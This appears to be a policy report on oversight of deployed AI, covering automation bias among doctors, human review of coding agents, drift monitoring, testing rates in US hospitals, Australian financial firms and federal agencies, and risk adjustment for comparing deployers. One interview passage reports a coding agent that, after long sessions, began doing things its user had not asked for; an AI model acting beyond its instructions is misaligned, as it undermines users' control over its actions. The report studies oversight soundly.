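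*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can make doctors perform worse than they would alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell further, from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

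Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. In a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered advice from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three cases. After adjustment, the second group scored 14 percentage points lower. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without it. They were free to ignore the advice, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

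Effort appears to be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A deployer can reduce the extra work fairly easily. For example, a screen discourages corrections if reviewers can approve a draft with one click but have to write a new one to reject it.

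None of these experiments reproduces ordinary working conditions. Between a fifth and a half of the relevant outputs were wrong, far more than most deployers would tolerate, and reviewers who rarely see errors may be even less alert to them. On the other hand, doctors in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, so they may be less careful than they would be at work. A deployer can measure its own reviewers' catch rate with a seeded-error test, which involves adding known errors to the work they review.

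Field evidence is scarcer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced programmers who use AI agents that plan and carry out coding tasks on their own. The programmers rarely watched an agent while it worked and relied mostly on checking the result. Because agents produce so much code, many used shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Several trusted the agent when they did not know a programming language or library well, even though a second opinion would have been most useful then.

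The programmers also took more care when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. This difference is justified. Several also limited what an agent could do before it started, for instance by listing things it must never delete or by running it in a sealed-off environment. These limits don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. But Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count the bugs that got through, and 12 of the 17 programmers worked for the same company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of how people review code than of how well they do it.

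How much human review a system needs is hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. One possible reason is that some systems are better at signalling which of their answers are doubtful. A deployer that copies another's review rate may therefore review too little or too much, even if the two systems have similar accuracy.

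### Monitoring after deployment

A local test cannot detect drift that begins later. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four machine-learning models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. The models' performance declined gradually as patient characteristics shifted, most noticeably at one year. This is a single study, and the right interval between checks will differ between systems, but it suggests that a hospital that checks once a year may discover a problem only after it has affected patients for months.

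Software agents can go wrong much faster. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent accumulated so much material that it began doing things he had not asked for. This was one person's impression in the summer of 2025, and newer agents may last longer. Still, an annual or even daily check would come too late to prevent this kind of failure.

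Monitoring is also difficult because a program's alerts can change the records used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture of the patient's body fluids and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the case then counts as a correct prediction. Conversely, if an alert leads to treatment that stops a patient from deteriorating, the alert counts as a false alarm. Bielick and colleagues cite a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions gradually made those predictions look less valid.

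A hospital that tracked only accuracy might therefore withdraw a program because it was helping. To guard against the opposite mistake, Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived and found no significant change. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

This evidence shows that AI systems' performance declines over time and that monitoring can detect the decline. Whether monitoring prevents harm depends on how quickly the deployer notices the decline and how it responds. No study appears to have compared the number of people harmed by similar deployers with and without monitoring.

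### Why records of good practice may predict little

It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a hospital reviews its AI outputs than whether the reviews protect anyone. Medicine has long experience with such process measures. In 2006 Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow published a study of 3,657 US hospitals, using ten measures that Medicare had begun to make public, such as how often a hospital gave aspirin and beta blockers to suitable heart-attack patients. They examined whether hospitals with better scores had fewer deaths, after adjusting for how ill their patients were.

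Hospitals that scored better on the measures had only slightly lower death rates. Among heart attack patients, hospitals at the 75th percentile of performance had 6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients within 30 days than those at the 25th, and 12 fewer within a year. For heart failure, the difference was only 1 or 2 per 1,000. Aspirin and beta blockers had done well in clinical trials, so the weak result does not mean that the treatments failed. Each measure covered a small part of what keeps a patient alive, and the rest of a hospital's care could be good or bad regardless of its score. Hospitals may also score so similarly on a measure that it can explain little of the difference in their death rates.

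A process measure also records that something happened without recording how well. This is a modest problem for drugs, because an aspirin tablet is much the same everywhere, but it could be severe for AI oversight. A hospital could truthfully report "tested on local data" whether it counted every sepsis score until discharge, which gave an AUROC of 0.87, or only the scores before the first sign of treatment, which gave 0.47. Similarly, "a doctor reviews every message" was true of all 20 physicians in the experiment with drafted replies, whether or not they corrected the planted errors. A more useful record would include the result of the check, such as the AUROC before treatment or the share of planted errors that reviewers corrected.

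### Grading the three practices

The grades below rate each practice as a way of reducing harm. Local testing gets the highest grade, although the link between finding a fault and preventing an injury is based on reasoning rather than a trial.

| Practice | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | The Epic sepsis model fell well short of the vendor's figures at most sites, and varied widely even within one network | Well supported, if the deployer acts on the result |
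| Human review | Reviewers often let errors through, but combinations of people and AI did better where people were the more accurate party | Supported only in some conditions |
| Monitoring | Four models declined noticeably within about a year, but no study counted the harm that monitoring prevented | Untested |

A deployer that uses a risk model without testing it locally therefore needs a good reason, such as having too few cases for a meaningful result. It should then look for other deployers with similar patients and pool data with them. The absence of a human reviewer is weaker evidence of a fault than the absence of a local test. A deployer could justify having no reviewers by showing that its previous reviewers made correct outputs wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. A deployer that keeps its reviewers should be able to say how many errors they catch. The lack of trials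 on monitoring is a poor excuse for never testing a model again, because a three-year-old result may no longer hold for a hospital's current patients.

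## How far practices differ among hospitals, financial firms and government agencies

Local testing is the best supported of the main safeguards, so it matters how many deployers do it. The best figures come from a survey of American hospitals, two regulators' reviews of Australian financial firms, and the public list of AI systems that US government agencies keep. Hospitals answered a questionnaire about themselves, Australian regulators questioned firms and read their internal documents, and US agencies filled in a form. The percentages are therefore hard to compare across sectors, but practices differ widely within each one.

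### American hospitals

In a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association, 71 per cent of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records. Predictive AI here means software that classifies patients or gives them a risk score, as the Epic sepsis model does. The association sends its yearly questionnaire about computer systems to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the subject complete it. Between April and September 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute-care hospitals replied, a response rate of 51 per cent. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published the results on predictive AI in September 2025.

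Hospitals with predictive AI reported what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or hospital group.

| Check | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first column makes testing look more widespread than it is, because it counts a hospital with ten models even if it tested only one. The second column counts hospitals that tested all or most of their models, which is closer to what a patient would want to know. Its figures have risen from 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias a year earlier.

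Only about 3 per cent of hospitals said they had tested no model for accuracy, and 5 per cent said they had tested none for bias (100 minus the first and last columns). Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the "don't know" answers, which came from the people supposed to know most. Some of them may work for large hospital groups where another department holds the results. But if the best-informed person in a hospital cannot say whether anyone has tested its models, the hospital is probably not making much use of the tests.

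The averages conceal large gaps between kinds of hospital. These are the shares that ran each check on all or most models in 2024:

| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the market-leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| With any other record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Part of a multi-hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
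| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Independent hospitals are the most worrying group. They were a little over half as likely as hospitals in groups to test most of their models for accuracy, and the share that did so had fallen from 44 per cent the year before. There is no obvious reason for a sepsis score to need less testing in an independent hospital. Some of the gap could be justified, because ONC's comparison does not account for what each hospital uses its models for, and a hospital that uses AI only to schedule appointments has less to test. A shortage of money and skilled staff is the more likely cause. If so, local testing depends on a hospital's resources when it should be routine.

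The record vendor matters almost as much. Customers of Epic, the market leader, may find testing easier because Epic supplies the tools, or they may be larger and richer hospitals. ONC reports the figures for each characteristic separately, so they don't show which explanation is right. The for-profit figures are also less reliable than they look, because the sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals. If a few chains own many of them, a handful of head offices could account for most of the answers.

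In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey to count how many of the three checks each hospital ran on most or all of its predictive models. Of the 1,752 hospitals with such models, 46.7 per cent ran all three, 32.6 per cent ran none, and only about a fifth ran one or two.

That split is much sharper than the separate percentages suggest. In this analysis, 65.6 per cent of hospitals tested for accuracy, 52.9 per cent tested for bias and 53.3 per cent monitored. If those decisions were independent, about 18 per cent of hospitals would do all three and about 8 per cent would do none. Hospitals seem to either have a system for checking AI or lack one. Survey habits may also account for part of the pattern, since people filling in a grid often tick the same column all the way down.

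Everson and colleagues' percentages are also about five points lower than ONC's, although both come from the same questionnaires. Everson and colleagues counted hospitals whose models are outside the electronic record, while ONC left those hospitals out. A five-point difference between two surveys could therefore be due solely to the choice of denominator.

Some hospitals adopted newer tools despite weak checking. Among those that ran none of the three checks consistently, 28 per cent already used generative AI, which writes text, in their records. Hospitals that ran all three were as likely to be planning to adopt it the following year as to be using it already.

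ONC found that only 3 per cent of hospitals had nobody accountable for evaluating predictive models, while 74 per cent had more than one body accountable and a quarter had four. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one, or each may assume that another has done the work. A weaker source, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, describes a survey of 233 health systems by a finance association and a market-research firm. Nearly 70 per cent of finance chiefs reported some governance structure for AI in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2024. In Donabedian's terms, this is evidence of structure only.

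Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81 per cent of hospitals used some form of AI and 77 per cent used generative AI. Their figures come from the 2025 round of the survey, which had a response rate of 55 per cent. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Hospitals that had adopted generative AI were more likely to get it from outside firms (85 per cent) than from their record vendor (61 per cent). The study covers adoption and suppliers but not testing, so the 2024 answers appear to be the latest national figures on testing. Those answers concern risk scores, and a hospital that tests its sepsis model properly may have no method for testing drafted notes.

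### Australian financial firms

A regulator can require more detail than checkbox answers. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises financial services and consumer credit, required 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers to list the AI they were using or developing as of December 2023 that affected consumers. ASIC then read their policies and risk assessments, and met 12 of the firms in June 2024.

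The firms in ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) reported 624 uses of AI. Three firms had more than 100 each, while 11 had fewer than six. Most were well-understood statistical models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will default, and only 5 per cent of the systems in operation were generative AI. ASIC compared how much each firm used AI with how developed its AI governance was.

| | Less developed governance | More developed governance |
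|---|---|---|
| **Significant AI use** | 2 firms | 8 firms |
| **Limited AI use** | 9 firms | 4 firms |

The grid is more useful than a plain count of policies because it takes into account how much each firm uses AI. Eleven of the 23 firms had weak arrangements, but nine of those made little use of AI. An insurer with two minor models may not need an AI committee. The other two firms, in the top left-hand cell, have no obvious excuse. Both were fairly small, and neither used generative AI. They had deployed systems that affected consumers without considering the particular risks of AI or changing their existing controls, which were too weak for the purpose.

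ASIC describes one firm that had ten uses of AI but no AI strategy, and had not rated the risk of any of them. One model scored loan applicants on how likely they were to default, and a bad score could mean a smaller loan or none. About ten months after the firm began using the model, an internal report to a senior committee described it as a "black box" and noted missing documents and the lack of a monitoring process. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. It also planned to expand its use of AI because it feared being "left behind" by competitors.

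Reading documents also revealed differences that a questionnaire would have missed. Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", and all of these firms could have given the same answer on the hospital survey. In some cases, the phrase meant that a person made each decision with the model's advice. In others, it meant that someone saw the exceptions, had helped train the model or tested it occasionally.

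Monitoring varied just as much. Two lenders had similar models for predicting default. When an outside supplier recalibrated the scores from one lender's model, the lender lacked the time to test the change thoroughly and kept no record of its effects. The other lender noticed odd scores during a routine weekly check, traced the cause and looked for customers who might have been harmed, but found none. There is a strong case that this difference was unjustified, since both models could lead to an applicant being refused a loan.

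Some safeguards were rare throughout the group. Twelve firms had an AI policy that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and ten had one that covered telling consumers about AI. None appeared to have set up a specific way for consumers to contest an AI system's output. Some firms pointed to their ordinary complaints procedure, but customers are unlikely to complain about an AI system if they don't know it exists.

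ASIC chose firms that it thought likely to use AI, so the 23 do not represent Australian finance as a whole. The ratings in the grid are ASIC's own judgements of each firm relative to the others. ASIC did not examine whether any model had harmed consumers, so the ratings do not show whether the eight firms with strong governance treated their customers better than the two with weak governance.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, reported in a letter on a late 2025 review of selected large firms (APRA, 2026). All of them were adopting AI, including for claims and loan applications, but governance had not kept pace. Few had continuous checks to detect drift or bias promptly, and many relied on occasional tests of a sample. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. Some firms depended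 on a single supplier for many of their AI uses, and few had tested what they would do without it.

ASIC predicted in 2024 that the gap between AI use and governance would probably grow. APRA's letter is consistent with that prediction but cannot confirm it, because it gives no counts and covers different firms. APRA looked only at some of the largest firms, while the two that worried ASIC most were small, so the letter doesn't show whether firms like those two have improved.

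### US agencies and high-impact AI

Most US government agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, including planned and pilot uses. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 list, 69 per cent more than in 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses but counts 56 agencies. It reports growth of 105 per cent because it starts from a lower figure for 2024.

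GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, examined 20 agencies' 2022 lists of AI uses and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them. Part of the recent growth in listed uses comes from changes in what agencies count. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA, the space agency, went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects.

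Agencies must take special care with *high-impact* uses. The rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which Russell Vought issued in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes their access to credit, housing, jobs and public services. An agency with such a use must do seven things:

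1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the conditions it will meet. An agency without access to the model itself can send it queries and observe the output.
2. Write an impact assessment, and have somebody who did not help to develop the system review it.
3. Monitor the system for declining performance and for harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
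6. Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Take account of comments from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026, after which they were supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer may also waive a requirement that would increase the risks or seriously obstruct the agency's work, but must explain why in writing.

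Every agency must meet the same minimum requirements for high-impact AI uses, so where those requirements apply depends on which uses get that label. The 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, about 12 per cent of the total. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register compiled from OMB's data file, breaks them down by agency.

| Agency | AI uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
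| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, where software helps doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research, which justifies a low figure. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain. Brookings counted 89 uses there that support health and medical services, compared with 166 at Veterans Affairs. If both departments applied the definition in the same way, more than two of those 89 uses should probably be high-impact. Some may be early research, so the low figure is unexplained for now, and someone should ask about it.

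Agencies also differ in how they decide which AI uses to label high-impact. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 compliance plans that agencies published that year. The Department of Energy had set up a working group, which wrote a checklist. The Department of Transportation had a review committee and a dedicated database. Some smaller agencies reported no high-impact uses and only outlined how they would recognize one. Two agencies could therefore label the same software differently without either breaking a rule.

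### When deployers decide whether the rules apply

The previous administration had used a broader test, which covered AI that "significantly influenced" a decision affecting rights or safety. The new definition let agencies reconsider their labels. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Among them, 175 uses with the old label kept an equivalent one and 32 lost it. Eight others were labeled high-impact for the first time, including some in medical diagnosis and billing.

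Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law-enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, including some that sort reports of threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32 uses, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A further 110 uses in the 2025 list belong to categories presumed high-impact under Vought's memorandum, but the agencies concluded that these uses were not high-impact.

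Some of these decisions may be right, since a program that searches old reports for an investigator does not decide what happens to anyone. But a program that ranks threats determines which ones an agent reads first, and perhaps which ones nobody reads in time, even if an agent makes every decision to investigate. Experiments with doctors have shown that people readily accept an AI system's mistakes, so a decision officially based on a person's judgment may really depend on the system's output. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, which partly accounts for this problem.

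Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the earlier policy, thought it might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. Her test would also cover many trivial uses, so officials would still have to judge which ones are important. Relabelling also matters for research, because any comparison that uses the agencies' own labels to adjust for risk will count a downgraded system as safe.

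The April 2026 deadline led agencies to relabel more of their AI uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It reported that Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others out of deployment, which freed them from the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one of its laboratories. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

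NASA said that its one high-impact AI use had proper safeguards, but its own list showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include an app that identifies people in the street from a photograph. These departments may still have put the safeguards in place, but the public cannot tell whether they did.

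FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that did not count as high-impact anyway. A waiver requires a written risk assessment and a public summary. Deciding that a use is not high-impact is more attractive to an agency because it avoids all seven requirements at once, although the agency must still document the decision if the use belongs to a category presumed to be high-impact.

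New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for bias by race and sex, and the employer must publish the results and notify applicants. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.

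For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report might have used no such tool, decided that their tool fell outside the law, or broken the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so failing to find an audit cannot count as finding a violation. The paper's title refers to this situation.

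The 18 audits probably also give too favourable a picture. Auditors report an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. Most hiring tools may be fair, or employers with poor results may have found reasons why the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues regard employers' discretion as a possible explanation.

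### What missing answers allow one to conclude

The federal list has a column for each safeguard, and most of the columns are empty. AI Analytics sorted the agencies' answers for the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies described testing before deployment as established for 45 uses and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318.

Of the 127 uses with an answer, 45 (35 per cent) had established testing. Applying that rate to all uses assumes that those without an answer are similar, but agencies may leave the field blank because they have nothing good to report. Counting each blank as a "no" lowers the rate to 10 per cent. That estimate is no better founded, since a busy official may have done the test and skipped the form.

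A safer method is to work out both extremes. Let *N* be the number of uses, *a* the number with the safeguard established, and *m* the number with no answer. If none of the silent uses has the safeguard, the true share is *a*/*N*. If all of them have it, the share is (*a* + *m*)/*N*. So

*a*/*N* ≤ true share ≤ (*a* + *m*)/*N*.

For testing, the lower bound is 45/445, or 10 per cent, and the upper bound is 363/445, or 82 per cent. The gap between them always equals *m*/*N*, the proportion of missing answers, so a larger list with the same proportion of blanks would not narrow it.

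| Safeguard | Established | No answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 318 | 10% | 82% |
| Independent review | 37 | 318 | 8% | 80% |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 318 | 9% | 80% |
| Appeal process | 16 | 317 | 4% | 75% |

These bounds assume the answers are accurate, although no outsider has audited them. The bounds also count "in progress" as not established. The appeal row includes 34 uses for which agencies considered an appeal inapplicable.

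Some of the blanks are legitimate. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to complete the safeguard fields only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and Veterans Affairs alone has more than 100 high-impact uses that are not deployed. But this cannot excuse most of the blanks for systems in operation. Brookings found that over 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information.

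Because the blanks are counted by use and Veterans Affairs accounts for nearly half of all high-impact uses, that department can change the national figures by filling in a form. If the 90 deployed uses it updated around the April deadline are among the 318 blanks, and testing is established for all of them, the lower bound for testing would rise from 10 to 30 per cent, possibly without any new tests.

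Missing survey responses can also distort comparisons between groups. For example, *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) used another survey by the American Hospital Association, in which 2,290 of 4,305 hospitals answered questions about AI. Only 31 per cent of hospitals owned by private-equity firms responded, compared with 58 per cent of non-profit and government hospitals. The study measured whether hospitals had fully integrated AI into at least one area of their work, so it covered adoption rather than safety.

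Among hospitals that answered, 31 per cent of the private-equity hospitals and 34 per cent of the others had fully integrated AI. Counting every hospital that did not answer as a "no" lowers these figures to 10 and 20 per cent, which makes private-equity hospitals appear far behind. If all of those hospitals are instead counted as a "yes", the figures rise to 79 and 62 per cent. The two ranges overlap so much that the data alone cannot establish which group uses AI more.

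The survey on hospital testing has the same weakness, though it is less obvious from the headline figures. Of the responding hospitals with predictive AI, 71 per cent had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 15 per cent did not know, so the true share in this group is between 71 and 86 per cent. But 49 per cent of all hospitals did not reply. If they use predictive AI at the same rate as the rest, the national share could be as low as 36 per cent (0.51 × 0.71) or as high as 93 per cent (0.51 × 0.86 + 0.49).

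The truth is unlikely to be near either end. ONC gave more weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that tended not to respond, which corrects for differences in size, ownership and region. This weighting cannot correct for differences in diligence that affect whether otherwise similar hospitals answer questionnaires about AI, and those differences may well be related to whether the hospitals test their models.

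Collecting a few of the missing answers would narrow the range of possible results, which better statistics alone cannot do. An inspector could randomly pick 60 of the 318 federal uses with no answer and ask each agency for its test report. If 15 of the 60 had one, the best estimate would be that about 28 per cent of all 445 uses did, with a margin of error far smaller than the present range of 72 points. ASIC went further because it could require answers from every firm in its review. Even so, the firms did not identify the technique behind 13 per cent of the models they were using, in some cases because the vendor had not told them.

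## Comparing deployers that face different risks

If every deployer reported how many people its AI systems had harmed, those doing the most dangerous work would probably report the highest figures. Hospitals faced this problem in the 1860s, after Florence Nightingale published figures showing higher death rates in London hospitals than in provincial ones. Iezzoni, in *Risk adjustment for performance measurement*, quotes a critic who called the comparison fallacious because London hospitals took in the worn-out workers of Soho, while country hospitals treated "apple-cheeked farm-labourers", probably for rheumatism and sore legs.

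Risk adjustment corrects a comparison for such differences. The method comes from hospitals, and the deployers below are invented.

### Observed and expected harms

The usual method is *indirect standardization*, which compares an organization's harms with the number a typical organization would have had on the same cases. An analyst sorts the decisions into risk classes and finds the harm rate for each class across a large reference group. Multiplying each rate by the number of decisions the organization made in that class, and adding up the results, gives the expected harms. If *O* is the number of harms recorded, *n*ₖ the number of decisions in class *k*, and *r*ₖ the reference rate for that class, then

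observed-to-expected ratio = *O* / (*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + …).

Suppose that in the reference group 0.1 per cent of low-risk decisions and 1 per cent of high-risk decisions harm someone.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk decisions | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| High-risk decisions | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Harms recorded | 38 | 74 |
| Raw harm rate | 0.38% | 0.74% |
| Expected harms | 9 + 10 = 19 | 2 + 80 = 82 |
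| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.0 | 0.9 |

B's raw rate is almost twice A's, but B did slightly better than a typical deployer would have done with B's decisions, while A did twice as badly as a typical deployer would have done with A's. A ratio of 1 means average for the reference group, which may still be dangerous. If no deployer in the group tested its system, a deployer that also did no testing could easily have a ratio of 1.

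Real comparisons use many more than two classes. Analysts fit a regression model to national data, estimate each patient's probability of death and add up the probabilities to get the expected number of deaths. *Regional variation in access to and quality of acute stroke care* (Hengel, Nimptsch and colleagues, 2024) compares the 16 German states this way, adjusting for age, sex, type of stroke and 14 groups of other illnesses. In 2020 one state had 49 per cent more deaths than expected, which gave it an adjusted death rate of 13.3 per cent, against 9.0 per cent nationally.

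### Why A and B cannot be ranked

The ratios do not show that A is more than twice as dangerous as B. Suppose low-risk decisions caused 27 of A's harms and 6 of B's, while high-risk decisions caused 11 of A's and 68 of B's. Both deployers then harmed people in 0.3 per cent of low-risk decisions, three times the reference rate. In high-risk decisions, A's rate was 1.1 per cent and B's was 0.85 per cent. A's ratio is much worse mainly because A makes more low-risk decisions, which both deployers handle badly.

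*Direct standardization* avoids this by applying each deployer's own rates to one common set of decisions. On the two deployers' combined 11,000 low-risk and 9,000 high-risk decisions, A's rates would produce 132 harms and B's about 110, so A's harm rate is about 20 per cent higher on that mix.

The direct method needs a reliable rate for every class at every deployer, which is seldom available. *Direct risk standardisation*, a comparison of 146 English hospitals, found that every hospital had no patients with some combinations of characteristics. The rankings also depended on the method, as two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardization were not among the worst 40 under an alternative that closely reproduced the official indirect ratios.

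In *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, Shahian and Normand (2008) examined 4,393 heart bypass operations at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to the other hospitals' patients as a whole to compare it with the group, but some pairs of hospitals had patients too different to compare directly. The same caution would suit a public table of deployers. Readers should compare each deployer's ratio with 1, and should rank deployers against each other only if they handle similar cases.

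### What to adjust for

In 2011 Medicare's administrators asked a committee of statisticians to review their hospital death rates. Their report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), recommends adjusting for patients' condition on arrival but never for what happens to them afterwards. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, strongly predicts death. But if it develops in hospital, poor care may have caused it, and adjusting for it would excuse that care.

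For deployers, the equivalent of arrival is the moment a case reaches them. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) provides a useful test. It warns against any variable whose recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age and home address pass this test. The table applies it to AI.

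| Characteristic | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|
| Stakes, such as the size of a loan or the severity of an illness | Yes |
| Population, such as age or irregular income | Usually, though this can hide worse treatment of some groups |
| Reversibility | Only where it follows from the decision itself |
| Autonomy | Only where the task requires it |
| Local testing, human review, monitoring and appeals | No |

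Adjusting for reversibility and autonomy requires care because deployers partly control both. Removing a kidney is inherently harder to reverse than blocking a payment card. But if one bank's refusals are easier to reverse because it has a good appeal process, adjusting for reversibility would remove the benefit of that process from the comparison. Some autonomy is also inherent in the task, since software that stops fraudulent payments has to act within a fraction of a second at any bank. A bank that lets software reject mortgages without human review, however, has chosen that autonomy, and its ratio should include the consequences.

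Statistics cannot settle whether a comparison should adjust for the population a deployer serves. Ash and colleagues use the example of race in comparisons of hospitals. If minority patients have worse outcomes everywhere, including race in the model raises the expected deaths at hospitals that treat many of them. This gives those hospitals credit for difficult work, but it also makes the worse outcomes part of the standard. Leaving race out may penalize hospitals for the patients they serve. For a lender with many applicants whose incomes are irregular, publishing the ratio with and without an adjustment for irregular income would at least make the problem visible.

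The reference rates can also be wrong. If most high-risk decisions happen at careless deployers, the 1 per cent rate includes the effects of carelessness, and a careless deployer will look normal. Ash and colleagues suggest accounting for hospitals' own characteristics when estimating how dangerous each kind of case is, then calculating expected deaths as though every patient had gone to a typical hospital.

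Process measures need different treatment. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains in *Risk Adjustment* (2017) that it does not risk-adjust them but restricts each one to patients for whom the process is appropriate. A survey of local testing should likewise include only hospitals for which that testing is appropriate.

### The choice of model and version

A deployer's choice of AI model is the hardest case. It resembles the hospital characteristics, such as having a specialized cardiac unit, that caused the most disagreement in the debate over Medicare's ratios. If such a unit saves lives, a hospital's ratio should reflect that, and comparing the hospital only with others that have one would hide the benefit. A safer model is a similar advantage, but the vendor built it, and a small hospital may have to use whatever model comes with its records system.

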